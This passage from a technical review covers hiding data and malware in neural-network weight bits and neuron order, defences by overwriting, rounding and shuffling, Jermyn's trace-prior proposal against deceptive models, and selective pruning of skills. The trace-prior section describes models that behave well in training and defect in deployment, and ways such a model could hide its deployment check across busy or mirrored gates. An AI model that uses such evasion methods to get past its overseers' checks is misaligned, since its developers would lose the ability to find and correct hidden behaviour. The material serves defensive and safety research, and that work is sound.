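where $s$ is the sign bit, and $e$ and $f$ are the exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers. The exponent fixes the rough size of the weight, and the fraction adds precision. The low-order bits are those at the bottom end of the fraction. Replacing the lowest $n$ of them changes the weight by a proportion smaller than $2^{n-23}$, which is about one part in four million for $n = 1$, 0.8% for $n = 16$ and 12.5% for $n = 20$.

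Overwriting the lowest 16 bits of a weight of 0.1 keeps it between about 0.0996 and 0.1001, and overwriting the lowest 20 bits keeps it between about 0.094 and 0.102. Experiments are needed to test whether a network still works after changes of that size to every weight.

### Measuring the spare room

The first experiments on storing data in unneeded weight bits were small. In *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained three networks to sort 15,356 malicious programs into ten families. They then overwrote the lowest $n$ bits of the weights with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and measured accuracy for each $n$ up to 32. In all three networks, at least 20 bits per weight could be overwritten with little effect on accuracy, but accuracy collapsed at some larger $n$.

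Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, extended the test to ten models using a fixed rule. They found the smallest $n$ at which accuracy had dropped by 1% and counted $n - 1$ bits per weight as spare. The number of spare bits depends on how much accuracy loss the rule allows. One small network that appears in both studies, with an original accuracy of 84%, has 21 spare bits if any accuracy above 80% is acceptable, but only 19 under the 1% rule.

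The ten models had between 19 and 27 spare bits per weight. Any figure above 23 means that the text reached into the exponent. The model with 27 was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. That figure would mean that a weight could change by a factor of more than 30,000 without harm, which is hard to believe, and the explanation that such models need little precision doesn't seem enough. The number of spare bits can also vary within one network. InceptionV3, an image classifier, had 25 per weight in the layers that Agrawal and colleagues had retrained and 14 in the rest.

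For VGG16, another image classifier, the result was 20 spare bits in each of 14,719,818 weights. The total is

$$14{,}719{,}818 \times 20 = 294{,}396{,}360 \text{ bits} \approx 36.8 \text{ MB}$$

at eight bits to the byte. All the weights together take up 58.9 MB, so more than 60% of the file was available for other data.

Larger networks on a harder task gave similar results. Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, tested nine image classifiers on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They set low-order bits to zero instead of filling them with text, and stopped when accuracy had dropped by more than 1%. Because they wanted to save electricity, they also pruned the same networks by deleting the smallest weights until accuracy reached the same limit. The table shows seven of the nine networks. The room for data is the number of weights times the spare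 bits per weight, converted to megabytes.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Spare bits per weight | Room for data | Share of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 8.0 | 18 | 18 MB | 34% |
| ResNet18 | 11.7 | 19 | 28 MB | 28% |
| InceptionV3 | 27.1 | 20 | 68 MB | 35% |
| ResNet101 | 44.5 | 18 | 100 MB | 27% |
| AlexNet | 60.0 | 24 | 180 MB | 46% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88.0 | 19 | 209 MB | 27% |
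| VGG16 | 138.0 | 20 | 345 MB | 61% |

(VGG16 has far more weights here because Agrawal and colleagues had replaced its large final layers with a small one.)

These figures are approximate. Mei and Stamp give AlexNet's original accuracy as 60.6% in one place and 51.1% in another, and in their summary ResNet18 lost 1.3 points despite the 1% limit. The AlexNet result is also surprising, because setting 24 bits to zero removes the whole fraction and the last bit of the exponent, leaving the size of each weight correct only to within a factor of four. But the other networks all have 18 to 20 spare bits, and only a large error would change the conclusion that more than half of each file contributes almost nothing to accuracy.

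### Why pruning misses it

Every weight has low-order bits, including the weights the network needs most. A defender who deletes idle neurons therefore leaves the low-order bits of the remaining neurons' weights in place.

Mei and Stamp could prune 27% of the weights in ConvNeXt-Base, but the other 73% still have 19 spare bits each, enough to hold about 153 MB of hidden data. Deleting idle neurons instead of small weights would change which weights remain, but the remaining weights would have the same spare bits. The pruned network could therefore pass a performance check while still containing a large hidden file almost intact.

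Pruning removes data stored in the weights it deletes. Agrawal and colleagues mention earlier work that hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB AlexNet file by replacing entire weights that contributed little, which lowered accuracy by about 1%. Pruning those weights would destroy the malware, provided the software writes zeros into the file. Some pruning tools only mask a component, which means they multiply it by zero when the network runs. The original weights then stay in the file until someone makes the change permanent.

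### Removal that follows from the operation

Zhang and colleagues describe a solution that already works for pictures. A censor who suspects that people are hiding messages in the low-order bits of image files can randomise those bits in every image. This destroys any messages without the censor having to identify which images contained them, and images without messages look the same as before.

Foundjem and colleagues apply this to networks and prove that it works. Let $P$ be the hidden data, stored only in a certain set of bits, and let $G$ be the string that the defender writes over all of those bits. $G$ can be random, a fixed pattern or all zeros, provided that its choice does not depend on $P$. If $T$ stands for the contents of the bits afterwards, then

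$$\Pr(T = g \mid P = p) = \Pr(G = g) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } g$$

The bits have the same probabilities whatever the hidden data were, so the mutual information between $P$ and $T$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is zero. No decoder can recover the data from those bits, however much computing power it has.

The proof does not depend on what the data were, how anyone encoded them or whether they existed, so the defender needs to know only where data might be. She also does not need a behaviour test or a retraining test to confirm the removal. Retraining can't restore a document from bits that no longer depend on it.

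Deleting an idle neuron's weights gives the same guarantee that whatever they held is gone. A backdoor may also be in neurons that the network needs, but the defender can overwrite the low-order bits of every weight at once, because those bits have little effect on any weight's value.

A performance check is still useful for showing how many bits the defender can overwrite before the network performs worse. It provides no evidence that hidden data have been removed, but no such evidence is needed for these bits. *(A)iSpy* (2026) reports that setting low-order bits to zero changed perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, by less than 0.02% in all 104 configurations tested. It also reports that the loss of hidden data depended only on where the data had been stored.

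### Overwriting, rounding and noise

Foundjem and colleagues tested their method on four transformers, two that classify text and two that classify images. They hid two real pieces of malware in the weights, a 134 KB script and a program of about 9 MB, and then overwrote the lowest 19 bits. They could read back essentially every hidden bit correctly before the overwriting, but only about 50% afterwards, no better than guessing. Repeating the data several times or adding error-correcting codes made no difference, because the overwriting affected every copy. Accuracy fell by less than 1%, though they measured it on only 512 examples per model.

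They also tried adding random noise to the weights, which left about 69% of the hidden bits readable on average, with widely varying results. When they instead fine-tuned the model on 256 clean examples, recovery of the bits still differed measurably from chance. Both treatments change the weights without replacing the hidden bits, so how much survives depends on the size of the changes, and a defender would have to test for it.

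Rounding each weight to an 8-bit number reduced recovery to chance. It is also much more common than deliberate overwriting, since developers already round weights to make models smaller and faster. But its guarantee is slightly weaker than that of overwriting, because the hidden digits can affect the rounded result. Suppose someone stores data in the last two digits of weights with four decimal places. Overwriting those digits with zeros turns both 0.7312 and 0.7388 into 0.7300, which erases the data. Rounding to two places gives 0.73 and 0.74. Someone who knew that the second weight originally began with 0.73 could tell that its last two digits were 50 or more.

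The same thing can happen with 8-bit rounding. Its levels are evenly spaced, and for the largest weights in a layer, the range that 19 low-order bits cover is about four to eight times the gap between levels. The top few of those bits can therefore affect the rounded value. Foundjem and colleagues found no sign of surviving data after rounding, but that result covers only one way of reading the data back. They present rounding as a comparison, not a certified defence.

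Formats with fewer bits also leave less room for hidden data. Many language models now use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps the sign, the exponent and only seven fraction bits. Converting a 32-bit weight to bfloat16 by truncation discards its lowest 16 bits, so a network with 18 to 20 spare bits per weight would have two to four left. Agrawal and colleagues recommended smaller formats for this reason, and suggested that 8 bits would be more than enough for some models.

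### Data outside the overwritten bits

The guarantee covers only the bits that the defender overwrites. Foundjem and colleagues chose 19 bits per weight because they considered that the most they could overwrite without harming the model. Yet when they hid the same malware in as many as 23 bits per weight, accuracy fell by less than 1%. Even at 19 bits each, the larger file needs fewer than four million weights, a small share of a network this size. A defender has to overwrite bits in every weight because she doesn't know which ones hold data, whereas the person hiding the data only has to alter some of them. Hidden data can therefore sit in higher-order bits than the defender can overwrite without harming the model, and good accuracy does not rule this out.

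Redundancy also helps hidden data survive if some of the copies lie outside the overwritten bits. Data spread thinly over many weights can survive even when some of those weights are removed. In *Unified Steganography via Implicit Neural Representation*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2025) hid content in networks that each store a single image, sound or scene, and the content survived pruning of the smallest 20% of weights.

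*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) hides data in the order of a layer's neurons rather than in the bits of individual weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes, so the order can carry a message. Four neurons have 24 possible orders, which is enough for four bits, and Mistral 7B, an open language model, can hold about 714 KB this way. Wood and Stringer filled that space with an animated image and recovered it perfectly.

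The defender can also remove these data without detecting them, by putting the neurons in a random order. If every order is equally likely, the result is independent of the message. Wood and Stringer used a variant that moves every neuron, and could no longer extract the image afterward. Reordering leaves the network's function unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in practice the order of additions slightly affects rounding errors. The reordered model's top prediction matched the original's at about 98.7% of positions in the test text.

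They also recommend reordering the weights to counter data hidden in low-order bits, and this stopped extraction in every trial on TinyLlama, a small language model. An earlier reordering method that left the embedding layer (the table that turns tokens into numbers) unchanged failed every time the data were in that layer. But reordering only scatters low-order bits, since each weight keeps its bits when it moves. Anyone who could reconstruct the old order, perhaps by comparing the weights with those of an unshuffled copy, could recover the data. Reordering therefore suppresses data in low-order bits, while overwriting those bits removes the data.

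Neither operation removes content from the function the network computes. The first toy network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$, has a backdoor that depends on the numbers 10 and 0.5. In 32-bit form, the lowest 20 bits of both are already zero, so setting them to zero leaves the backdoor unchanged. Real backdoors use numbers whose low bits are not all zero, but an overwrite mild enough to preserve the normal task may well preserve the backdoor too. A defender also cannot count on finding such content by inspection. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) proves that deciding whether a network contains a second one, hidden with a secret key that the inspector lacks, is NP-complete in general, so no known method can solve every case in a feasible amount of time.

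## A proposal to penalise machinery never used in training

If pruning often misses hidden behaviour, another option is to prevent a network from forming idle parts. Jermyn (2022), in *Training Trace Priors*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), proposed penalising any part of a model that is never used on the training data. Jermyn calls the post working notes, and it reports no experiments. It is still useful here because the objections in the comments mostly apply to pruning idle parts as well.

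### The premise

Jermyn is concerned with deceptive models, which have goals their developers did not intend, behave well while they can tell that they are in training, and pursue their own goals once deployed. Such a model needs machinery that specifies when and how to defect. If that machinery became active during training, the model would do worse at its task, and training would move on to a better model. The machinery must therefore have stayed inactive in any deceptive model that gets through training. Jermyn concludes that rarely active machinery is suspect in any model, because training never tested what it does.

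The proposal is for developers who train their own models and worry about behaviour that nobody put there, unlike the backdoors of 2018, which an attacker planted. An attacker who controls the training can leave the penalty out, and one who only poisons the data can get past it because the poisoned examples activate the backdoor during training. One of the image backdoors that Li and colleagues studied used 250 poisoned images, so training would have activated the parts behind it many times.

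### Counting what each gate does

Jermyn states the idea for Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each output 0 or 1. The penalty takes the form of a prior, a weighting over possible models that makes training more likely to arrive at some than at others. To compute it, one runs a circuit on $N$ training inputs and records the share $p_i$ on which gate $i$ outputs 1. The first version gives the circuit a weight of

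$$P \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \big[\,p_i \ln p_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]\Big)$$

Each gate contributes its entropy, which is zero if the gate always gives the same output and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it outputs 1 half the time. A gate stuck at one value therefore halves the circuit's weight compared with a balanced gate. Jermyn exempts constant input wires, since a circuit may need some fixed values. The formula also needs a second prior that penalises complexity, because otherwise adding useless but balanced gates would increase a circuit's weight.

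Jermyn then drops this version because it penalises rare but legitimate functions. Suppose an image classifier has one sub-circuit for cats and another for dogs, and dogs are rare in the training data. The dog detector is mostly off, so the prior penalises it, even though training has tested it on every dog. A strong enough penalty could produce circuits that scramble their calculations only because this makes them look balanced.

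The replacement penalises only extreme imbalance:

$$P \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \big[\,p_i^m + (1-p_i)^m\,\big]\Big)$$

When $m$ is large, the bracket is close to zero for most values of $p_i$ and rises to 1 only when $p_i$ is very near 0 or 1. The aim is for each gate to produce each output at least $q$ times during training. The table shows four gates with $N = 10{,}000$, $q = 10$ and $m = 3{,}000$.

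| Gate | Inputs on which it outputs 1 | Entropy (higher is better) | New penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat detector | 6,000 | 0.673 | 0.000 |
| Dog detector | 40 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Gate that just meets the minimum | 10 | 0.008 | 0.050 |
| Check for deployment | 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The dog detector scores almost as badly as the check for deployment under the entropy version, but it does as well as the cat detector under the new version.

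This works only if $m$ is large enough, and the value Jermyn suggests, which grows with the logarithm of $N/q$, is too small. A gate that outputs 1 exactly $q$ times gets a penalty of about $e^{-mq/N}$, which is small only if $m$ is several times $N/q$. Here $N/q$ is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9. With $m = 6.9$, the dog detector's penalty would be 0.97, so the change would hardly have helped it.

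With more data, the prior allows rarer functions. A gate that is needed on one input in 100,000 would probably never switch on in 10,000 inputs, but would do so about 20 times in two million. A developer who wants more evidence before trusting a gate can raise $q$.

Applying this to a neural network is harder. Jermyn suggests strengthening a neuron's outgoing weights the first $q$ times it is active and the first $q$ times it is inactive, counting only recent training examples. A commenter objected that such a count does not look differentiable. Ordinary training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights, and a count jumps from one whole number to the next. Jermyn had in mind adjusting the weights directly, outside the normal training steps, and agreed that an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, would be cleaner.

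### How this relates to pruning

Pruning deletes idle parts after training, while the trace prior penalises them during training. Both methods assess a part by its activity on a particular set of inputs, and both assume that the unwanted behaviour has parts of its own. The advantage of penalising during training is that if a useful function loses its parts, the network can still rebuild it elsewhere.

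A follow-up post, *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, brings the two closer together. It argues that if a gate's output never varies in training, the circuit should receive that output as a constant input instead of computing it. That amounts to pruning the gate and putting its usual value in its place, which need not be zero. The difference matters for a network like this one, where $x$ is again the ordinary, positive input and $t$ is the trigger, always 0 in the tests:

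$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t) - 10$$

When $t = 0$, the second neuron outputs 1 and $y = x$. When $t = 1$, it outputs 0 and the answer is 10 too low. A search for dormant neurons would miss this neuron because it is on in every test. Setting it to zero would make every answer wrong, but replacing it with the constant 1 leaves $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and removes the hidden behaviour. Testers should therefore look for neurons that never change as well as those that are never on.

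The same rule can delete machinery that a model will need later. In the follow-up's example, a circuit simulates particles, and only some pairs interact in the training data. Under the prior, the circuit would compute interactions only for those pairs, so it would give wrong results the first time a different pair interacted.

### Coverage in software testing

Jermyn compares the idea to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs to explore what it can do. Fuzzers often rely on code coverage, a record of which statements or branches the tests have run. If a program contains the instruction "if the password is xyzzy, delete all files", a coverage report will mark the deletion as never run. An engineer can then read that line and either write a test that reaches it or remove it.

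According to *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), people usually measure coverage because tests that run more of the code are more likely to find its faults. Coverage can also guide the search for new tests. In *How hard is it to guide test case generators with branch coverage feedback?*, Khuong (2020) gave a test generator feedback about which branches it had reached, and the generator then needed fewer attempts to find Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library.

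Before Jermyn's post, *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, had already applied coverage to neural networks. It introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. For ReLU neurons and a threshold of zero, the uncovered neurons are exactly those that are strictly dormant, with zero output on every test input. The 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so an ordinary test set can leave a large part of a network unexercised.

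High coverage gives little reassurance, though. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron, and reports that unusual inputs could still trigger new behaviour after coverage had reached 100%. The networks and thresholds probably differed from those in *DeepXplore*, which would explain why full coverage was so much easier to reach. Software has the same problem, since a line that divides one number by another can run correctly in a thousand tests and then crash when the second number is zero.

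A simple count also ignores how strongly a neuron activates. In the comments, Jermyn wondered whether a version for neural networks should favour a broad spread of activations. Researchers who test neural networks already had a measure of this kind. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes k-multisection coverage, which measures how thoroughly test inputs cover the range of values a neuron takes on the training data.

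### Hiding the check among busy gates

Jermyn's post describes what he considers a very big problem with the proposal. A model could use different parts of its network on different inputs to check whether it is in deployment, so that no single gate is idle.

Suppose one bit of the input decides which of two gates does the check, while the other does ordinary work that gives 1 half the time. On 10,000 training inputs, each gate does the check about 5,000 times, always with the answer 0, and ordinary work the other 5,000 times. Each therefore outputs 1 on about 2,500 inputs and easily passes the test with $q = 10$, even though the check has never come out positive. Choosing among eight gates would take only three bits of the input.

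A commenter described another way to make every gate appear to be used. The model contains two copies of its circuit. On each input, it randomly picks one copy to run normally and inverts the output of every gate in the other. The final stage discards the inverted copy's answer. A check for deployment that would otherwise output 0 throughout training now outputs 1 half the time in each copy.

Jermyn accepted that this works but was not very worried by it, because it doubles the size of the circuit. If each gate adds at least one bit under the complexity prior, mirroring a circuit of 1,000 gates adds at least 1,000 bits. Looking at gates in pairs would also expose the mirroring, since a gate and its mirror image never give the same output. But neither answer deals with a check that moves around, which may need only a few extra gates.

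This is why Jermyn estimates that the prior provides only "a few bits" of pressure against deception. Each bit halves the odds of a deceptive model relative to an honest one. If the two were equally likely at first, three bits would reduce the chance of deception to one in nine. If deceptive models were 1,000 times as likely as honest ones at first, they would still be 125 times as likely afterwards. A stronger penalty would not help much either, because a model that hides its check is penalised only for the extra gates.

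The same commenter compared this to attacks on ordinary software that reuse fragments of code already on the machine. Such an attack can look much like normal use because it runs the same instructions in a different order, so checking which individual instructions run cannot detect it.

### The effect on ordinary learning

Another objection was that the penalty might disrupt learning long before a network was capable of deception. The commenter imagined a classifier trained only on photographs of dogs. The right answer is always "dog", but a newly initialised network has random weights, so it gives a different nonsensical answer for each photograph. Its neurons almost certainly also incur the penalty. Training would have to fix both problems at once, and each correction could undo the other.

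On this account, the network might find a scrambled arrangement that satisfies the penalty before learning its task. The scrambling would burden honest and deceptive networks equally, so once it was in place, the penalty would no longer favour the honest ones. The developer would also have a network whose functions were spread over many shared neurons, and the backdoor experiments showed that pruning does badly on such networks.

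Jermyn replied that the objection applies to the entropy version, which pushes every gate towards 50%, and that he had dropped that version for this reason. Requiring $q$ examples of each output creates no such pressure. This answers the objection well for the dog detector that is rarely on, but less well for the classifier that sees only dogs, where a neuron can legitimately be constant. If that classifier were a Boolean circuit, the solution would be to replace it all with a single constant wire. Jermyn conceded that gradient descent, which changes a network in small steps, cannot jump to that solution, and that a prior that behaves well for circuits may behave badly for neural networks.

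### Weight decay as a simpler alternative

A different commenter asked whether weight decay, the slight shrinking of weights during training, already does the job. In its common form, the update at each step is

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $L$ the error on the training data. For a neuron that is never on, the gradient is zero, so nothing opposes the shrinking. After $T$ steps, each of its weights has been multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. The commenter called this "use it or lose it".

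Suppose the first toy network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$, is trained on clean data with $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, and the bias decays as well. The trigger originally lowers the answer by 5. After 1,000 steps it still lowers it by 4.1. After 10,000 steps, the second neuron's weights and bias are at 37% of their original size, and the trigger lowers the answer by 0.68. The earlier argument that fine-tuning leaves dormant neurons untouched therefore holds only without weight decay, though a short run with weight decay changes them little. This form of decay also never shrinks weights exactly to zero. The commenter preferred L1 regularisation, which does, because it subtracts a fixed amount at each step.

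Jermyn liked the suggestion but thought a model could escape it the same way it could escape his own penalty, by using every weight for something useful. The commenter agreed that a circuit that both helps with the task and is deceptive is the more worrying case. If the check for deployment moves around the network, every weight involved in it also does ordinary work on other inputs, so training preserves those weights.

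The commenter then asked what would produce such an arrangement. Choosing where to put the check requires its own weights, which would also decay unless they were useful. A model could in theory manipulate its training to protect them, but a model capable of that would probably have better options, such as breaking out of training.

Jermyn answered that the check for deployment could move between layers without any manipulation, as a side effect of a design that training favours anyway. A model might learn to act as an interpreter, a general mechanism that runs programs written in some internal language, because this is a useful way to handle complicated tasks. Each layer would execute the next line of the program, so if an earlier loop ran for longer on some inputs, the check would run in a later layer.

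Jermyn's example shows that a moving check does not require deliberate hiding, but nobody in the thread offered evidence that trained networks work this way. The commenter's case is stronger for machinery that has no other function, because weight decay erodes it without anyone having to find it. Weight decay cannot erode a backdoor while poisoned examples remain in the training data, since those examples keep producing gradients that maintain it.

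Developers may have other reasons to use more weight decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, found that stronger weight decay during a language model's initial training made it learn better from further training and gave it more structured internal representations. They were not looking for hidden behaviour, so whether stronger decay removes any is an open question.

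### Bad behaviour without unused parts

The most serious objection is that hidden behaviour may not need any unused machinery. A commenter gave the example of a model trained on sums like 1 + 3 and 2 + 5, always with single digits and the smaller number first. When asked for 10 + 2, it answers 12. This is a new kind of input, but the model may be using the same algorithm as in training, without activating any part that was unused then. A harmful answer could arise in the same way if an algorithm that did well on every training input does something unwanted on a new one.

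This happens in the second toy network, and a single gate can do the same. Suppose a gate computes "$x$ and not $t$", where $x$ varies and $t$ is 0 throughout training. The gate returns $x$ on every training input, so it outputs both 0 and 1 many times and passes the count for any reasonable $q$. When $t$ becomes 1, the gate always outputs 0. Only the input wire $t$ stayed constant in training, and Jermyn's rule exempts it.

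Jermyn granted the point and restated his premise, saying that a model cannot be deceptive without hidden behaviours, "suitably defined". A good definition might therefore still give developers something to penalise. This is reasonable, but he no longer claims that developers can find hidden behaviour by looking for parts that training never used, which is what made the proposal practical.

Research on coverage gives this objection some support. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested neuron coverage measures on five transformer language models and four tasks. Inputs designed to make the models fail raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs that merely contained noise did. Coverage evidently rises because an input is new, whether or not the model gets it wrong. Using coverage to guide the creation of test inputs produced slightly more failures, though they report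 the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

Coverage was better at measuring how varied a test set is. It tracked the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. These results don't test Jermyn's premise directly, because the failures came from ordinary models rather than models with a hidden check. But they are the same kind of failure as in the addition example, where familiar parts produce a bad answer to an unfamiliar input.

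If the active parts reveal so little, testers can instead measure how thoroughly their tests cover different situations. *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, a post that borrows its method from self-driving car testing, proposes mapping the circumstances in which a model might misbehave. One dimension of the map could be the type of temptation, such as profit or self-preservation, and another the model's role, such as assistant or chief executive. Testers would record how often they had tried each combination and how often the model failed, then extend the map as they learned more.

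The post argues by analogy and reports no results. Its approach avoids the problem with the addition example, since a map that included two-digit numbers would lead testers to try 10 + 2 regardless of what the neurons were doing. The approach is less help against a trigger that nobody has thought to put on the map. The post also warns that coverage is less useful for security than for safety, because failure rates mean little when an adversary can choose the worst case every time.

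## Pruning a chosen skill out of a language model

Searching for idle parts makes sense when nobody knows what information is hidden in a network. A developer who can name the unwanted content and collect examples of it can instead look for the parts that are active on those examples. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) use this approach, which they call selective pruning, to remove skills from language models, mainly the ability to predict computer code. Selective pruning is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills.

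The 2018 backdoor defence deletes neurons that are barely active on ordinary data. Selective pruning instead deletes neurons that are highly active on the unwanted skill and matter little elsewhere. It therefore needs a dataset that represents the skill to remove (the forget set) and one that represents the abilities to keep (the retain set). The method cannot score neurons without a forget set, and Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that developers will often lack one.

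The work grew out of a March 2023 post on the LessWrong forum and a later workshop paper, *Dissecting Large Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2023). The original question was whether a language model has separate parts for separate abilities. If it does, deleting one part should remove one ability.

### Scoring a neuron on two datasets

Pochinkov and Schoots observe that most neurons output zero, or close to it, on most inputs. They treat zero as the default and measure a neuron's importance by how far its activations depart from it. For a neuron $n$ with activation $z(d)$ on each item $d$ of a dataset $D$, they try four measures:

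$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{d : z(d) > 0\}}{|D|}, \qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} |z(d)|$$

$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} z(d)^2}, \qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} \big(z(d) - \bar z\big)^2}$$

The first is the share of items on which the neuron is active. The second is its mean absolute activation, which is also the numerator of the dormancy score. The third gives more weight to large activations, and the fourth measures how much the activation varies around its mean $\bar z$. The second did well most consistently, and the main results use it.

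A neuron's score is the ratio of its importance on the two datasets:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

Pruning starts with the neurons that have the highest scores. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It also lowers the scores of neurons that are barely active on both datasets, which could otherwise have a large ratio despite contributing very little.

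Suppose the forget set is four tokens of code, the retain set is four tokens of ordinary text, and $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore in the first two rows.

| Neuron | Activations on code | Activations on text | Mean on code | Mean on text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 12 |
| B | 5, 7, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

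Selective pruning deletes A first. B is twice as active as A on code, but it stays because it is almost as active on ordinary text. C is deleted last, although a search for dormant neurons would delete it first. If C holds a backdoor, or knowledge of a programming language missing from the four tokens, selective pruning leaves it in place.

### Fifty rounds of deletion

The scores change as neurons disappear, because the remaining neurons receive different inputs and some can take over work that deleted ones used to do. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore prune in a loop:

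1. Run the model on both datasets and record the activations, using 100,000 next-token predictions.
2. Compute every neuron's score.
3. Delete the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores by setting their incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases to zero.
4. Measure the model on both datasets, then return to step 1.

After 50 rounds, no feed-forward neurons are left. The researchers ran the loop to the end to record the whole trade-off. A developer would stop once the forget score was low enough or the retain score had fallen too far. Scoring once and pruning in a single step did about as well as the loop at first, but later it sometimes improved the skill the model was supposed to lose.

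They applied the loop to four families of language models: OPT and Galactica from Meta, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in masked words. The largest model had just under seven billion parameters. The forget set was code from GitHub. The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of its code removed.

In the largest OPT model, pruning could cut accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. Cutting code accuracy by about 80% reduced general accuracy by 20%. The further 45% loss on code therefore came with a further 15% loss on general text, a worse ratio than for the first cut. This is what one would expect if the loop deletes specialised neurons first and then shared ones.

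Perplexity shows the same imbalance. When the OPT model's perplexity on code had risen 64-fold (six more bits per token), its perplexity on general text had doubled (one more bit per token). Even so, doubling the perplexity on general text would be unacceptable in most products.

"Accuracy" here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. Many tokens in code are spaces, line breaks and brackets, so accuracy is little direct evidence of whether the model can write a working program. When Pochinkov and Schoots excluded the 50 most common tokens, they found a slightly clearer separation between the skills.

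The result also depends on which skills the developer wants to separate. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code while keeping general text. In an image classifier, removing the ability to recognise birds while keeping the other classes was comparatively easy.

### Feed-forward neurons and attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned attention layers. They define an attention neuron as a single number in the output of a head, before the model adds that output to its other calculations. At each of the 50 steps, they measured the gap between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text, and they compared the two kinds of neuron by the largest gap.

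| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Feed-forward neurons separated the skills better in three of the four models, by a wide margin in OPT, but in Pythia there was practically no difference. Deleting whole attention heads separated the skills much less well than deleting individual neurons.

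Pythia is also the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, since it should encourage a model to keep spare copies of them. They now suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only four models that differ in many other ways. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a better test.

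The largest gap is a generous measure because it comes from the most favourable of 50 steps and doesn't account for how much general ability the model has lost by then. It is suitable for comparing kinds of neurons, but a developer would need to know how much general ability the model loses as pruning removes the chosen skill.

### What a test on both datasets adds

The test on the retain set is an ordinary performance check, which an untouched model would also pass. The test on the forget set is a behaviour test, which the developer can run because she knows what she is trying to remove. A ruined model would pass the behaviour test, so she needs both tests to confirm that the model has lost the chosen skill and kept the others.

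Pochinkov and Schoots pruned Llama 2-7B to remove toxic language, deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons. The share of toxic outputs among 1,000 samples fell from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round of the same size, MMLU accuracy dropped to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. The share of toxic outputs was still zero because the model was producing garbled text.

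Even the successful first round tested only one opening, the same few words at the start of all 1,000 samples. None of the outputs was toxic, so by the $3/n$ rule, the toxic rate for that opening is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This result sets no limit on the rate for other openings.

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) used selective pruning as a baseline on four newer models with two to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on solving primary-school maths problems and writing short Python programs, which is closer to real use than next-token accuracy. Selective pruning removed the maths skill and kept the coding skill. But when the goal was to remove coding and keep maths, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons.

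Li and colleagues attribute this to neurons that coding and maths share. They found such neurons in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, including one that responded to programming keywords, operators and numbers. Shared neurons probably contribute, but they don't easily explain why such a small deletion ruins everything the model does. The collapse looks more like the one in Llama 2, which Pochinkov and Schoots attribute to a few "critical neurons" with very large activations. If the cause is the same, the ratio selected neurons that had higher activations on code but that the model needed for any text.

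### What a fall in coding accuracy leaves open

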